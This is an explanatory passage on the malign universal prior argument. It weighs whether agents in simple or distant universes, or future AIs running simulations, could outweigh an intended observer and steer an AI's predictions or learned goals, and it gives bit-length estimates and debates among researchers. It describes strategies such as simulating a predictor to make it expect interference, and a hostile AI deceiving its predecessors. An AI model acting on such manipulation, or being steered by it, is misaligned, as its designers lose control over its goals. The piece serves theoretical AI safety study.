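Not every civilisation has to find this attractive. Christiano notes that a civilisation could decide at random, with a probability of 1%, to make the attempt, and otherwise use its resources for other things. This reduces the weight behind the attack by a factor of 100, or just under 7 bits. He considers this a small reduction, and it is small compared with the thousands of bits that a description of our universe might need. It matters more for the dominance condition. If the agents' program is exactly as long as the intended one, trying 1% of the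 time gives them 1% of the intended observers' weight. The agents can then overturn a decision only if the intended observers prefer their own choice by a margin of 0.01 or less.

The search for targets may take much more computing power than simulating one AI, and the agents could use that power for things they value directly. Xu replies that the computing power needed is largely fixed, so agents can spread it over many targets, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others. He accepts that there could be a problem if a decision depends on precise historical detail. A month of typing is that sort of data, since one wrong keystroke eliminates the program.

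Adversaries with different aims could also cancel one another out, and they may not try if they foresee this. Xu doubts that the cancellation would be complete, because a single simple universe may hold most of the hostile weight in any given prior. Even a hundred universes of equal weight could avoid a contest if each tried with a probability of 1%, and each would then expect about a hundredth of the prize. This works only if agents who can't communicate all reach the same bargain by reasoning and keep to it.

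Adversaries would also have no motive to manipulate the prior if nobody used it, and civilisations that understand the danger may all refuse to base decisions on it. But Xu objects that a civilisation with enormous computing power might start using a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone invented it, before anyone had noticed the problem.

### When the attack succeeds by default

Arbital gives three conditions under which we should expect the attack to work unless someone prevents it:

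1. The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, using naturalised induction (in which an agent treats itself as a part of the world it is studying) or something similar.
2. The AI thinks that distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories, the family to which timeless decision theory belongs, and to care about what happens in our future light cone.
3. The AI's goals depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that an outsider could exploit.

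The second condition is needed because no signal passes between the two sides, so the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. If the AI predicts that the superintelligence will simulate it many times, it may conclude that it is probably in one of those simulations. A superintelligence that uses a logical decision theory can anticipate this, and so has a reason to be the kind of agent that would run those simulations.

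The superintelligence would do even better if it created the expectation of simulations without running any. The discussion under the page suggests that an AI with a good enough model of the superintelligence would see through this bluff, in which case the superintelligence would run the simulations. An AI that could calculate the universal prior exactly couldn't be bluffed, because a program counts only if it actually prints the record. It also wouldn't need any opinion about superintelligences, because their programs would already be in the sum.

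Designers can do more about the third condition. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is supposed to do what its programmers mean, and it identifies them as whoever caused the keystrokes it receives. An adversary who changes its beliefs about where the keystrokes came from therefore also changes whose wishes it serves. He suggests adding a check that depends directly on something the AI senses, such as a switch. A distant superintelligence can't control the AI's beliefs about the switch, because the people standing next to it can press it. A scheme that takes its scores from whichever person appears to have produced a month of typing has no such check.

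Vanessa Kosoy gives a different set of conditions in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The AI must prefer simple explanations, be able to work out roughly what civilisations in simple universes would do, and use hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations and actions. She calls an agent with this last property cartesian, and such an agent must explain why it has these observations and not someone else's. An ordinary physical theory needs many extra bits to do this. But adversaries who want the AI to believe it is in a simulation would put its point of view somewhere very easy to specify in their own universe, so the simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits.

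Kosoy concludes that the problem would threaten any sufficiently powerful cartesian AI, whatever prior it uses, and that a robust defence probably has to remove the cartesian assumption. But Yudkowsky's conditions for the attack include naturalised induction, which is usually presented as the alternative to cartesian reasoning, so removing the assumption doesn't seem to be enough by itself. An AI that thinks of itself as part of the world still has to work out which part it is, and copies of it make that harder.

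### Where the adversaries could be

The agents in Christiano's 2016 argument live in universes unrelated to ours. Their main advantage is that their physics may be much simpler than ours. But they have no contact with us or records of us, so they have to discover the typist by simulating other universes from the beginning.

Adversaries could also live in our own universe, too far away for any signal to reach us. A program that contains them has the same physics as the program that contains the typist, so the length of the physics (about 16,000 bits on Hutter's estimate) cancels and only the pointers differ. These agents therefore gain nothing from the simplicity of their universe and must make their copy easier to find than the original. They already know the right physics, but they would still have to pick out the Earth's history from everything else those laws allow.

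A later AI that originates on Earth would have much less to discover. It would know the planet, the period and perhaps the person, and the month's typing might be in an archive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers using an AI purely as a predictor, and warns that a malign future superintelligence could run many simulations of that predictor to influence its output. By changing the simulation, the superintelligence could make the predictor predict almost anything, including that whoever is running the simulation will suddenly alter the world.

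Nelson's coin toss suggests why an AI that already controls the Earth might want to deceive one of its predecessors. If history could have gone either way, the AI that wins in one outcome can use simulations to influence an AI in the outcome where it loses. Alice's friendly AI does this to protect people, and a hostile AI could do it to gain a share of a world in which its own designers had failed.

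This source of adversaries also limits the questions people can safely ask a predictor. Suppose they ask it to assume that an event with a natural probability of one in a billion has happened and predict what comes next. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to being in a simulation whose operators would stage that event, then once it assumes the event, the simulation is about a thousand times more likely than the natural explanation. The prediction will then mostly describe what the operators would do.

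## Does running more copies give an adversary more weight?

An adversary with enough computing power could run the same imitation a trillion times. If the AI counts each copy equally, enough copies can outweigh almost any initial doubt, but most of that advantage disappears if the AI weights each copy by the length of the program that finds it.

### Counting every copy equally

In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, on Arbital, Christiano works through the first case. He imagines an AI, A, that does each task by predicting what its user would do and imitating that. About one task in a hundred, chosen at random, goes to a human instead.

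Someone sends A a message telling it to run a program P, which would start N copies of A, each in A's exact current state. Inside P, a program X makes every decision that would normally go to the human, and X always responds to this message by running P. The sender adds that there is a small probability ε that a similar attack has already compromised the computer, in which case P is already running.

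A human user would discard the message. But if A is one of the copies, the "user" it has to imitate is X, and X runs P. So A has to estimate how likely it is to be a copy.

Let p be the probability that A runs P. The copies exist if an earlier attack succeeded, or if none did and A runs P itself. The probability of this is

q = ε + (1 − ε) × p = ε + p − εp

On average, then, qN copies of A inside simulations are reading the message, and one A outside is reading it. If A counts them all equally, its probability of being inside is

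qN / (qN + 1)

Suppose q is 2^-20, about one in a million, and N is 2^40, about a trillion. Then qN is 2^20, so the odds are about a million to one in favor of A being a copy.

A's conclusion also changes q. If A thinks it is probably a copy, it will probably run P, which raises q almost to 1 and the odds to about a trillion to one. Because of this feedback, far fewer copies are enough. With 100 copies and a one-in-a-million chance of an earlier attack, A's first estimate of being a copy is only about one in 10,000. But A would then run P with that probability, making q about 100 times larger and raising the next estimate by about the same factor. The only value of p consistent with both equations is about 0.99.

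Christiano also considers a second rule. A first asks how likely P is to be running, and only then divides that probability between the copies and the original. If P is running, A is a copy with probability N/(N + 1), so the overall probability is qN/(N + 1). This can never exceed q. If q stayed at one in a million, even a trillion copies couldn't make A worry. In this example q doesn't stay there, because it includes A's own choice, and solving for p gives

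p = εN / (εN + 1)

With ε at 2^-20 and N at 2^40, the odds are again about a million to one. With 100 copies, p is about one in 10,000.

A doesn't have to start the copies itself. Distant or future agents could do it, and Christiano thinks their lack of contact with A would make little difference to the numbers. But A's choice then has no physical effect on q, so the feedback may disappear. Without it, the first rule still gives odds of a million to one, while the second leaves A at one in a million. (Christiano lists several possible remedies and thinks the problem is probably not a deal-breaker for this kind of AI.)

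### Counting by program length

The universal prior has no separate step for counting copies. But a program that prints what one particular copy types has to specify which copy, and specifying one of N copies takes about log2(N) bits.

Suppose the adversaries live in a universe that takes 300 bits to describe, and they run 2^40 copies of the person whose typing the designers recorded. We can ignore the bits needed to define what counts as a copy, because they are the same for one copy as for many. Each copy then needs 40 bits on top of the 300, which gives it a weight of 2^-340. Together the copies have a weight of

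2^40 × 2^-340 = 2^-300

A single copy would have the same weight, because it needs no number to pick it out.

| Number of copies | Weight of each, by program length | Total, by program length | Total, counting each copy equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-300 | 2^-300 | 2^-300 |
| 2^20 | 2^-320 | 2^-300 | 2^-280 |
| 2^40 | 2^-340 | 2^-300 | 2^-260 |

Now suppose the program that contains the real typist takes 280 bits, 20 fewer than the adversaries' program. If each copy counts equally, the adversaries match the typist's weight at about a million copies and have about a million times as much at a trillion. If weight depends only on program length, they have about a millionth of the typist's weight however many copies they run. Under the dominance condition, they can then overturn a decision only if the intended observers' margin is about one in a million or less.

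Even infinitely many copies wouldn't help an adversary. The numbers that pick out the copies have to form a prefix-free set, so by the Kraft inequality their weights add up to at most one. The same inequality limits every other kind of pointer, so all the programs that begin with the 300-bit description of this universe have a total weight of at most 2^-300.

This protects an intended observer who lives in a different universe from the copies, but gives less protection to one who shares their universe. Suppose a future AI on Earth runs 2^40 copies of the typist. A program that lists everyone who ever typed this record and picks one by number now has 2^40 + 1 people to choose from. The group has no more weight than the typist had alone, but almost all of it may now belong to the copies. The real typist would need a pointer that the copies don't share, such as "the first person to type this",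 which stays short however many copies come later.

### What extra copies can still gain

A pointer can also be a set of coordinates for the place and time the machine should read. Suppose a universe has 2^400 places to read, so that each set of coordinates takes 400 bits. If there is one copy, one pointer leads to it, and it gets 2^-400 of the universe's weight. If there are 2^40 copies, 2^40 pointers lead to a copy, and their combined share is 2^-360. Under this rule, an adversary's weight is proportional to the number of copies it runs. A commenter on Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) described the same effect, that the length of a pointer should fall with the logarithm of the number of copies.

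The universal prior includes both pointers that locate a copy by its coordinates and pointers that number the copies, and the shorter ones dominate. If it takes 150 bits to define what counts as a copy, numbering gives the copies 2^-150 of the universe's weight, whether there is one copy or a trillion. Running a trillion copies instead of one raises the coordinate pointers' share from 2^-400 to about 2^-360, which makes no practical difference to the total. Adversaries would have to run 2^250 copies before the coordinate pointers contributed as much as the numbering does.

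Copies are more useful as a hedge, because the adversaries don't know which rule will read their universe. If 1,000 rules of 50 bits each lead to different places, a copy in one of those places gets 2^-50 of the universe's weight, while copies in all of them get about 2^-40, a gain of about 10 bits. A trillion more copies in places that no short rule reaches would add almost nothing.

Adversaries can gain more by making one copy easy to find than by adding copies that are hard to find. Moving a copy from a place with a 60-bit pointer to one with a 20-bit pointer saves 40 bits, which raises its weight about as much as making a trillion equally weighted copies would. For example, they could build the largest solid object in their universe and write the record on it, because "the largest solid object" may be a much shorter description than any set of coordinates.

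### Weighting observers by simplicity

A person can use the same method to calculate how likely they are to be one observer rather than another. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed this on a mailing list in the late 1990s. The idea is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) plus "absolute self-selection assumption". In *UD + ASSA* (2005), the cryptographer Hal Finney presented it as his best account of a world in which everything possible exists. Christiano arrived at the same idea in 2011 and then credited Wei Dai.

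UDASSA divides a person's life into observer-moments, each too short for the person to notice any change. Each moment corresponds to a string of bits, and its measure is the total weight of the programs that print that string. You treat your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities proportional to their measures. Finney suspected that most of our measure comes from programs that combine a universe with a pointer.

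UDASSA's supporters have described the effect of copying in ways that seem to conflict. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* states that "copies count", even exact ones. Christiano agrees that two simulations of a brain generally have twice the probability of one. But he also imagines someone splitting a computer two atoms thick, which is running a simulation, into two computers, each one atom thick. This doubles the number of simulations but makes each one harder to specify, and he thinks the two effects can cancel.

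Coordinate pointers can explain both results. Before the split, a pointer could find the simulation through either layer of atoms. Both layers remain after the split, so the number of pointers doesn't change. A second computer built from new atoms would add pointers. Under this rule, weight depends on the amount of hardware rather than the number of minds, so an adversary could gain as much weight by running one copy on a large computer as by running many copies on small ones.

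*UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory, raises the same question using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember earlier wakings. If the programs for the three possible wakings are the same length, each waking has a probability of 1/3, and so does heads. But a program might use one bit to specify the coin's result and, after tails, another to specify which waking it is. Each tails waking then has half the weight of the heads waking, and the probability of heads is 1/2. The page doesn't settle whether the second waking requires an extra bit.

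The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the case for UDASSA and remains doubtful, but he grants that it handles infinity well. UDASSA can give infinitely many copies shrinking probabilities that add up to one, which is impossible with equal positive probabilities. It can also limit how much the number of observers counts as evidence. If every possible observer counts equally, a cosmological theory gains a factor of a trillion just by implying a trillion times as many people in your situation. Anyone who uses the universal prior to predict their own observations already needs some weighting of this kind, because their programs need pointers too.

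Carlsmith's main complaint is that UDASSA can treat identical people differently for trivial reasons. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and the shortest pointer uses the room number. On the machine he uses as an illustration, you are three times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 2. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of $5, so you should accept it. But you accept it both times you wake and lose $40 overall.

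Carlsmith also points out that nobody knows what the shortest pointers are. They might depend on room numbers, physical size, nearness to a landmark or something nobody has considered. The shortest program might not have separate parts for the universe and the pointer, because some of its bits could serve both purposes. He is open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, but he advises against making important decisions that depend on UDASSA and would look bad without it.

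The bet is a reason for a person not to adopt UDASSA as a guide to belief, but it doesn't change the weights in a value-learning scheme whose designers have already defined its goals by a sum over programs. Uncertainty about pointers is a more serious problem for those designers, because it prevents them from calculating how much weight a set of copies would have. They can still rely on the limit set by the adversaries' universe, which holds for every kind of pointer.

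### Is equal counting a mistake?

Wei Dai later gave up UDASSA. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he describes a prisoner whose mind a mad scientist has uploaded to a computer. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and will support the prisoner's family if the prisoner correctly guesses whether it landed on 0. If it landed on 0, the scientist makes 90 duplicates before the prisoner answers, so 91 identical prisoners give the same answer.

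There are 100 prisoners across the ten possible rolls, 91 of them in the case where the die shows 0. If they all count equally, the prisoner should be 91% sure of a 0. But guessing "no" supports the family in nine cases out of ten, so Wei Dai would guess that. A commenter objected that picking out one of the duplicates takes about 6.5 extra bits, which brings the probability of a 0 back to 10%. Wei Dai concluded that the prisoner should consider the measure of the outcomes he cares about and ignore how many copies of him there are.

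This supports "Who cares about simulations anyway?", another response that Christiano lists to the message about program P. But the prisoner knows what he wants, whichever copy he is. Christiano's A wants to do whatever its user would do, and its user is a human outside the simulation and X inside it. A value-learning scheme that takes its goals from whoever typed a record can't ignore where it is either, because its goals also depend on that.

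Christiano objected to equal counting more directly in the discussion under Arbital's page on distant superintelligences, where he called a uniform prior over observers "a critical learning failure". An AI that was 99.999% sure of being in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes by expecting its simulators to interfere. Christiano hoped it would learn after about a hundred such mistakes that it wasn't in a simulation. Equal counting can prevent that learning, because getting through one decision without interference doesn't reduce the number of copies the AI expects at the next decision.

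Christiano noted that AIXI doesn't count observers equally, because it also gives weight to predictors that reject the simulation argument, including some quite simple ones. Suppose one of these is 30 bits longer than the program that predicts interference. It starts with about a billionth of that program's weight, and running more copies doesn't change the ratio. Christiano thought people could reasonably debate whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but it would never reach the near-certainty that equal counting gives when there are enough copies.

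Yudkowsky questioned whether the AI would be making an error. Since the copies would take few resources to run, a superintelligence might really run millions of them, and the AI might be right to expect them. If the designers' safeguards removed only false beliefs, the superintelligence could get past them by making the belief true. If the AI counts every copy equally, the superintelligence could do this by running more of them. If the AI instead weights copies by program length, the superintelligence would gain little by running more, and would need to make a copy that takes fewer bits to describe than the real typist.

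## Which is cheaper to describe, the intended observer or the adversary's copy?

An adversary gains little by running more copies of the typist. It needs a copy that takes fewer bits to describe than the original, and whether it can make one depends on two sums.

The program that contains the real typist must specify our universe's laws and starting state, plus a pointer to one month of keystrokes on Earth. The adversary's program must also specify a universe, but any universe that produces capable agents will do. It needs an output channel that those agents can control, rather than a pointer to the keyboard. The comparison also depends on the agents' choices, since only some of them may ever try to influence the prior, and those that do will consider many decisions besides ours.

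Reducing a program's weight to a share p is equivalent to adding log2(1/p) bits to its length. If agents make the attempt with a probability of 1%, that adds log2(100), or about 7 bits. If they divide their effort evenly among 2^60 records, each record gets 2^-60 of their weight, which adds another 60 bits. In a deterministic universe, a single channel carries only one message, so agents with many targets have to split their channels among them. The program then needs those 60 or so bits to specify a channel that carries our record.

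Here is an invented example, with all lengths in bits:

| Item | Intended observer | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 400 | 300 |
| Pointer to the month's typing | 250 | – |
| Output channel that the agents control | – | 150 |
| Share of effort | – | 7 |
| Our record among the possible targets | – | 60 |
| Total | 650 | 517 |

The adversary's copy takes 133 fewer bits to describe than the original, so it gets about 10^40 times the weight. If the simplest channel the agents can control took 300 bits instead of 150, the copy would take 667 bits, 17 more than the intended observer, and the intended observer would have about 131,000 times the copy's weight. Under the dominance condition, that ratio would protect any choice that the intended observers prefer by a margin of more than about eight in a million.

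The descriptions of the intended observer and the adversary's copy are equally long when the channel takes 283 bits, but nobody can calculate the length of such a channel to within even a thousand bits.

### Constants that nobody has measured

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates the description length of the adversary's copy, using the Game of Life. Xu allows up to 6 bytes for the rules, 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

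The least certain figure is the 8 bytes for the starting pattern. Xu's reference points are a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and a pattern of 12 cells that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Both are far from intelligent life, and nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to it.

The length of a description of our own universe's physics is no better known. In Christiano's story about our descendants, a 22-state Turing machine describes all of that physics. If the machine uses two symbols, its table has 44 entries of about 6.5 bits each, or roughly 285 bits. But Christiano meant the story to be vivid rather than realistic, and he doubts that a Turing machine is the simplest way to describe our physics.

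Xu also compares the adversary's few bytes with the data behind an important decision, which would come to at least a megabyte. After seeing so much data, Xu argues, the prior contains only programs of at least a million bytes, which leaves plenty of room for a universe of scheming agents. But a program can be far shorter than what it prints. In the invented example, the intended program prints the whole record from 650 bits. The comparison shows that agents are simpler than a program that stores the data word for word, which nobody disputes. (Xu acknowledges that this part of the argument may have things in the wrong order.)

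The comparison also depends on the reference machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that the theorems people prove about algorithmic probability always hold for every universal machine. A lead of 133 bits could disappear on a different machine, which might shorten one program by 200 bits without changing the other. The 720-bit gap between the shortest and longest Game of Life programs is bigger than either total in the table.

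### The anthropic update

The agents need only 60 bits to single out our record, while the intended program needs 650 to reach it. If the agents instead chose universes and places at random, with the weights of the universal prior, they would copy the month's typing with a probability of 2^-650. That would add 650 bits to the 457 for their physics, channel and effort, making 1,107 in total, and the intended observer would easily outweigh the copy.

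Agents who want influence copy only the records that someone is using with a universal prior to make an important decision. If there are 2^60 such records and each takes 650 bits to describe directly, the records together hold 2^60 × 2^-650 = 2^-590 of the prior. By ignoring everything else, the agents can give each record 2^590 times as much weight, which shortens the description of each copy by 590 bits. Christiano calls this reduction the anthropic update.

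The agents therefore win if they control a bigger share of the prior than all direct descriptions of important records hold. In the example, those shares are 2^-457 and 2^-590, the same 133-bit difference as before. Christiano thinks the agents' share is probably much bigger in reality too.

If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, adversarial agents who skip the others save about 50 bits. The intended program gets no such saving, because it points to one place and the pointer is just as long whether or not anything important happens there. In Christiano's example, a camera that a robot uses to make decisions matters more than any other spot on Earth but is no simpler to describe.

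Part of the update concerns the reference machine, since the agents can concentrate on decision-makers whose machine happens to make the agents' own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Concentrating on important decisions saves about 10 more. These figures cover only the choice among civilisations that already use a universal prior, and most of the 590 bits in the example come from skipping places where nobody decides anything. If the whole update saved only 40 bits, the adversary would need 1,067 bits and would lose by 417. The result depends more on the size of the update's saving than on anything else in the comparison, and that saving is very hard to estimate.

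Christiano argues more generally that data will not wear down the agents' weight. Let q be the distribution of records that people feed into a universal prior for important decisions. If a predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then no predictor scores higher on average than q itself when the records come from q. Agents who reproduce q should therefore, on average, gain weight relative to their competitors as the data come in, or at least not lose any. Christiano put their initial weight at more than one in a million or one in a billion, counting only programs that do something interesting.

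However, the average covers all important decisions, while the designers care about only one. A program that fits their record perfectly and fails everywhere else, as the intended program does, has a terrible average score but loses no weight in the designers' calculation. The agents also have to find out what q is, which means surveying a vast number of universes.

### Can agents control an output they never see?

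In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that the agents could not carry out such a plan. He and Christiano discussed a camera on Earth instead of a typist, but the problem is the same.

Cohen imagined a Turing machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and prints to a separate output tape, which it never reads. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, another machine of equal weight prints a 0. The inhabitants have no evidence about which of the two machines they live in.

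Christiano argued that the data eliminate any program that misreads the agents' message. He also replied that doubt about whether a signal means 0 or 1 halves the weight of both the program that reads the message and the program that reads the camera, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

Cohen then gave the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, each tape with two symbols. The machine can be in 10 × 2^3 = 80 different situations, and in each one it may print 0, print 1 or print nothing. That allows 3^80 rule tables for printing, or about 10^38. Even if the agents know everything else about their machine, these tables are all equally likely. Their chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 3^80, however intelligent they are, and specifying it takes about 127 bits. In Cohen's view, agents who build a beacon in some special-looking place are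 assuming, without evidence, that what is important in their world is also important to the printing.

Christiano agreed with the bound but denied that it protects the camera. None of the 3^80 tables prints what a camera on Earth records. A program that does so needs many more states to find the camera, follow it through space and turn the magnetisation of a piece of hard drive into bits. So he compared all the ways of adding a reading rule to a given universe. A tiny fraction of those rules read the camera, another tiny fraction read something the agents have prepared, and the outcome depends on which fraction is bigger.

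The agents can also prepare for many rules at once. Christiano suggests that they could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a message, stage collisions at energies that never occur in nature, or build a quadrillion cameras. Suppose that a billion reading rules have equal weight, that one reads the original camera, and that the agents control what 1,000 of the others read. A bet on any particular rule would almost certainly lose, but 1,000 rules print the agents' message and only one prints the camera's record, so the agents have 1,000 times the camera's weight.

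Cohen's bound is correct, but it limits only the agents' chance of being right about one machine. Their ignorance alone doesn't settle the comparison with the intended program. The bound would stop the attack only if an ordinary camera were one of the likelier things for a program to read, which Christiano finds very implausible. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be a jumble of rapidly moving cells, whereas the agents could choose a time, place and format that suited the machine. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading the camera that Christiano couldn't match with a simpler rule for reading something the agents control.

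He conceded that the camera has two advantages, though he thought both were tiny. It comes earlier in history, and its world contains fewer interesting objects that a program searching for one might find instead. His reply gives a good reason to expect the agents' channel to be shorter to describe, but he didn't work out the length of any rule, so it doesn't show how much shorter.

Cohen also doubted that sensible agents would act on such a poor guess. Trying with a probability of only 1% is no better value. If $100 is too much for a pair of shoes, a 1% chance of buying them reduces the average cost to $1, but you get the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. Agents with 1,000 times the intended program's weight hold 99.9% of the total, and if they halve their chance of trying, they still hold 99.8%. This requires a large lead. Agents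 133 bits ahead could reduce their chance of trying by almost any factor and still hold most of the weight, but agents one bit ahead would lose their majority by halving it.

Cohen also objected that the agents might believe someone is running their universe to make predictions and will switch it off after the first wrong one. Most of them would then want to keep the output accurate in order to survive. Christiano answered that nobody has to be running their universe. He had in mind a system that reasons about what the prior contains and can consider what the agents would do without simulating them in full. But that leaves unclear whether the agents have any reason to act when they can affect only someone else's reasoning about them. Christiano named their motive as his main uncertainty about the whole argument.

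### A program that selects the important records itself

Cohen also proposed a different competitor to the agents, a program with an explicit instruction to search through universes for the records behind important decisions and print one. It would get the benefit of the anthropic update without needing any inhabitants, and nothing would lead it to depart from the record later. In the invented example, this program would also need about 60 bits to pick out our record, so it would beat the agents if the instruction took fewer than 457 bits. The record it printed would come from the real typist, so a value-learning scheme could count the program's weight on the intended side.

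Christiano thought the instruction would be long. It has to describe the universal prior in the prior's own language, which requires an interpreter for that language, and even a simple interpreter is usually much longer than the programs for the simplest universes. It also has to define what counts as an important decision. Agents can work these things out, so their program doesn't have to include them. Cohen replied that the agents' program still has to give rise to their abilities, and that if simple physics can give rise to life, it may just as easily give rise to the computation that the instruction needs.

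Late in the exchange, Cohen estimated the lengths of the two programs in bits, leaving out a basic amount that both need. His ranges are 50% intervals for the estimates he expected to reach after an hour's work.

| Item | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
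| They decide to copy records behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later depart from the record | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Program that selects the records directly | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about 10^20 times the agents' weight. After further discussion, Cohen reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still left the direct program 51 bits shorter.

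Christiano pointed out that the 15 and 5 bits together mean that only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He thought it fairer to compare a program that searches universes for important decisions with one that searches them for signals that agents have left to be found. He thought it extremely likely that the signals were easier to describe. Cohen first guessed that the two descriptions were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

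Cohen's direct program is the most promising competitor in the exchange because it removes the agents' biggest advantage. But his range for the output channel alone spans 132 bits, twice the lead he calculated. Both men also relied on intuition about programs that nobody has written.

Their discussion also clarified why agents can't improve their position just by choosing fewer targets. If each civilisation randomly picked one in every hundred important records, it would save about 7 bits on each record it chose, but 99% of civilisations would miss ours. The saving disappears when averaged over all civilisations. Narrowing the list helps only if the agents have some reason to keep our record on it.

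### Predictoria and Adversaria

In 2025 Cole Wyeth gave names to the two universes in the argument. Predictoria is the one where someone predicts with the universal prior, and Adversaria is the one whose inhabitants want to interfere. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a version by Wei Dai in which the comparison is unusually clean, because both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting states. The two hypotheses then have these lengths:

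Real Predictoria: laws + Predictoria's starting state + pointer to the planet

Simulated Predictoria: laws + Adversaria's starting state + pointer to the simulation

The laws cancel out of the comparison, and Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the description because it develops from the starting state. Wei Dai imagines a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of the planet, each with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If each reconstruction has about the same weight as the original, together they far outweigh it. He allows that some civilisations will never build such things, but the number of simulations more than makes up for that. If one civilisation in a thousand builds a trillion of them, the rarity of such civilisations takes about 10 bits off the simulations' combined weight, while the number of simulations adds about 40.

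As with copies of the typist, the 40-bit gain is real only if the shortest pointers work like coordinates instead of numbering the reconstructions.

Each day on which nothing strange happens should be evidence against a simulation. Wei Dai replies that Adversaria can stop a simulation soon after interfering and use the computing power to start another, which follows the real history up to a later date. So there would always be new simulations that had matched the real planet so far.

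Wyeth objects that a complete hypothesis also has to specify the moment of interference, and few moments have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^20 descriptions of under 20 bits, so in 2^40 seconds, or about 35,000 years, less than one second in a million can have one. Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, but Wyeth grants that this could take a very long time and that the fear of interference might be strongest around important moments.

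Without the assumption of shared laws, Wyeth reduces the question to whether describing Adversaria's physics takes more bits than pointing to one particular decision-maker in Predictoria. He once rejected the malign prior argument at this step because Adversaria also needs a pointer to the planet. He changed his mind about the step when he saw that Adversaria would simulate only decision-makers, so its hypothesis doesn't need most of the pointer's bits, whereas the plain hypothesis has to exclude dust clouds and the insides of stars explicitly.

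But the same reasoning limits the advantage. Because Adversaria is full of life, a program that already contains its physics needs few extra bits to define intelligence, and it can use that definition to find the intelligent beings in Predictoria. The pointer to a decision-maker therefore never has to be much longer than the description of Adversaria's physics. Suppose the obvious pointer takes 1,000 bits. If describing Adversaria takes 300 bits, and extracting and applying the definition takes perhaps 100 more, a program can reach the decision-maker in 400. The 100-bit figure is invented, and the strength of the limit depends on the true one.

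Wyeth lists several more conditions for Adversaria to succeed. Its universe must be simple, and intelligence must evolve there, because a program with intelligence written into it would be longer than a direct pointer to Predictoria. Life should also appear fairly early because, as the researcher Abram Demski noticed, simulations in the very distant future may need long pointers just to specify the time. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care about universes they can never reach. Predictoria should be simple too, or Adversaria will have to run far more simulations before it includes that universe. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, partly because the universal prior makes no allowance for running on a computer inside a universe, but he guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

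### Competition among adversaries

Adversaria may also have rivals. One critic of Christiano's argument suggested that civilisations with opposing values would dilute one another's influence until it was hardly worth having.

Christiano replies that this objection defeats itself, because if few agents are trying to manipulate the prior, plenty of influence is available and more of them will try. They will stop joining in only when the returns are no longer worthwhile, and by then manipulators hold most of the weight. This reply works only if enough of them can join. Competition can explain why agents stop short of their maximum weight, but it can't raise that maximum. In the version of the example where the adversary needs 667 bits, 7 of those bits come from its trying only 1% of the time. If it tried every time, it would need 660 bits, which is still 10 more than the intended observer needs.

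Dilution can still protect a value-learning scheme in a way that the reply doesn't cover. Suppose that the intended observers have 1% of the weight and that 990 adversaries have 0.1% each. Each adversary scores a different action at 1 and everything else at 0. The intended observers score their best action at 0.9 and each of the adversaries' preferred actions at 0.5. Their best action then has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, while each adversary's action has 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.006. The scheme therefore chooses the intended observers' best action, even though hostile programs have 99% of the weight.

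This protection fails if a few adversaries back the same action. If five do, the action's value rises to 0.01, and it wins. Christiano expects the agents to make such bargains early in their history and use their joint influence for a compromise between their values, though he describes this as a minority view. Wyeth doubts that bargaining is easy. No computer inside these universes can calculate the universal prior exactly, so their inhabitants may be unable to reason reliably about one another.

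Xu suggests that rivals may seldom compete over the same decision, since agents with different values will care about different decisions. That seems least likely to be true of decisions that set a powerful AI's goals, because almost any agent could use its help. But if a single simple universe holds most of the hostile weight, its agents don't need to bargain with rivals. If their program is 20 bits shorter than the nearest rival's, it has about a million times the weight, so the rival's opposition makes almost no difference.

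## Is this an attack, or correct reasoning about simulations?

If the adversary's copy takes fewer bits to describe than the original, anyone who predicts with the universal prior will conclude that the typist is probably a copy and that the typing may soon depart from what a real person would write. That conclusion might be right. If civilisations in simple universes run such copies, anyone in the typist's position should take the possibility seriously, and it seems odd to blame a well-founded belief on an attack.

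Cole Wyeth used to hold roughly this view. He thought the prior's probabilities should track reality, so if the prior predicted interference by "simulation lords", people should expect it too. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains why he partly gave up this view in April 2025.

### A prior that doesn't expect to be inside a computer

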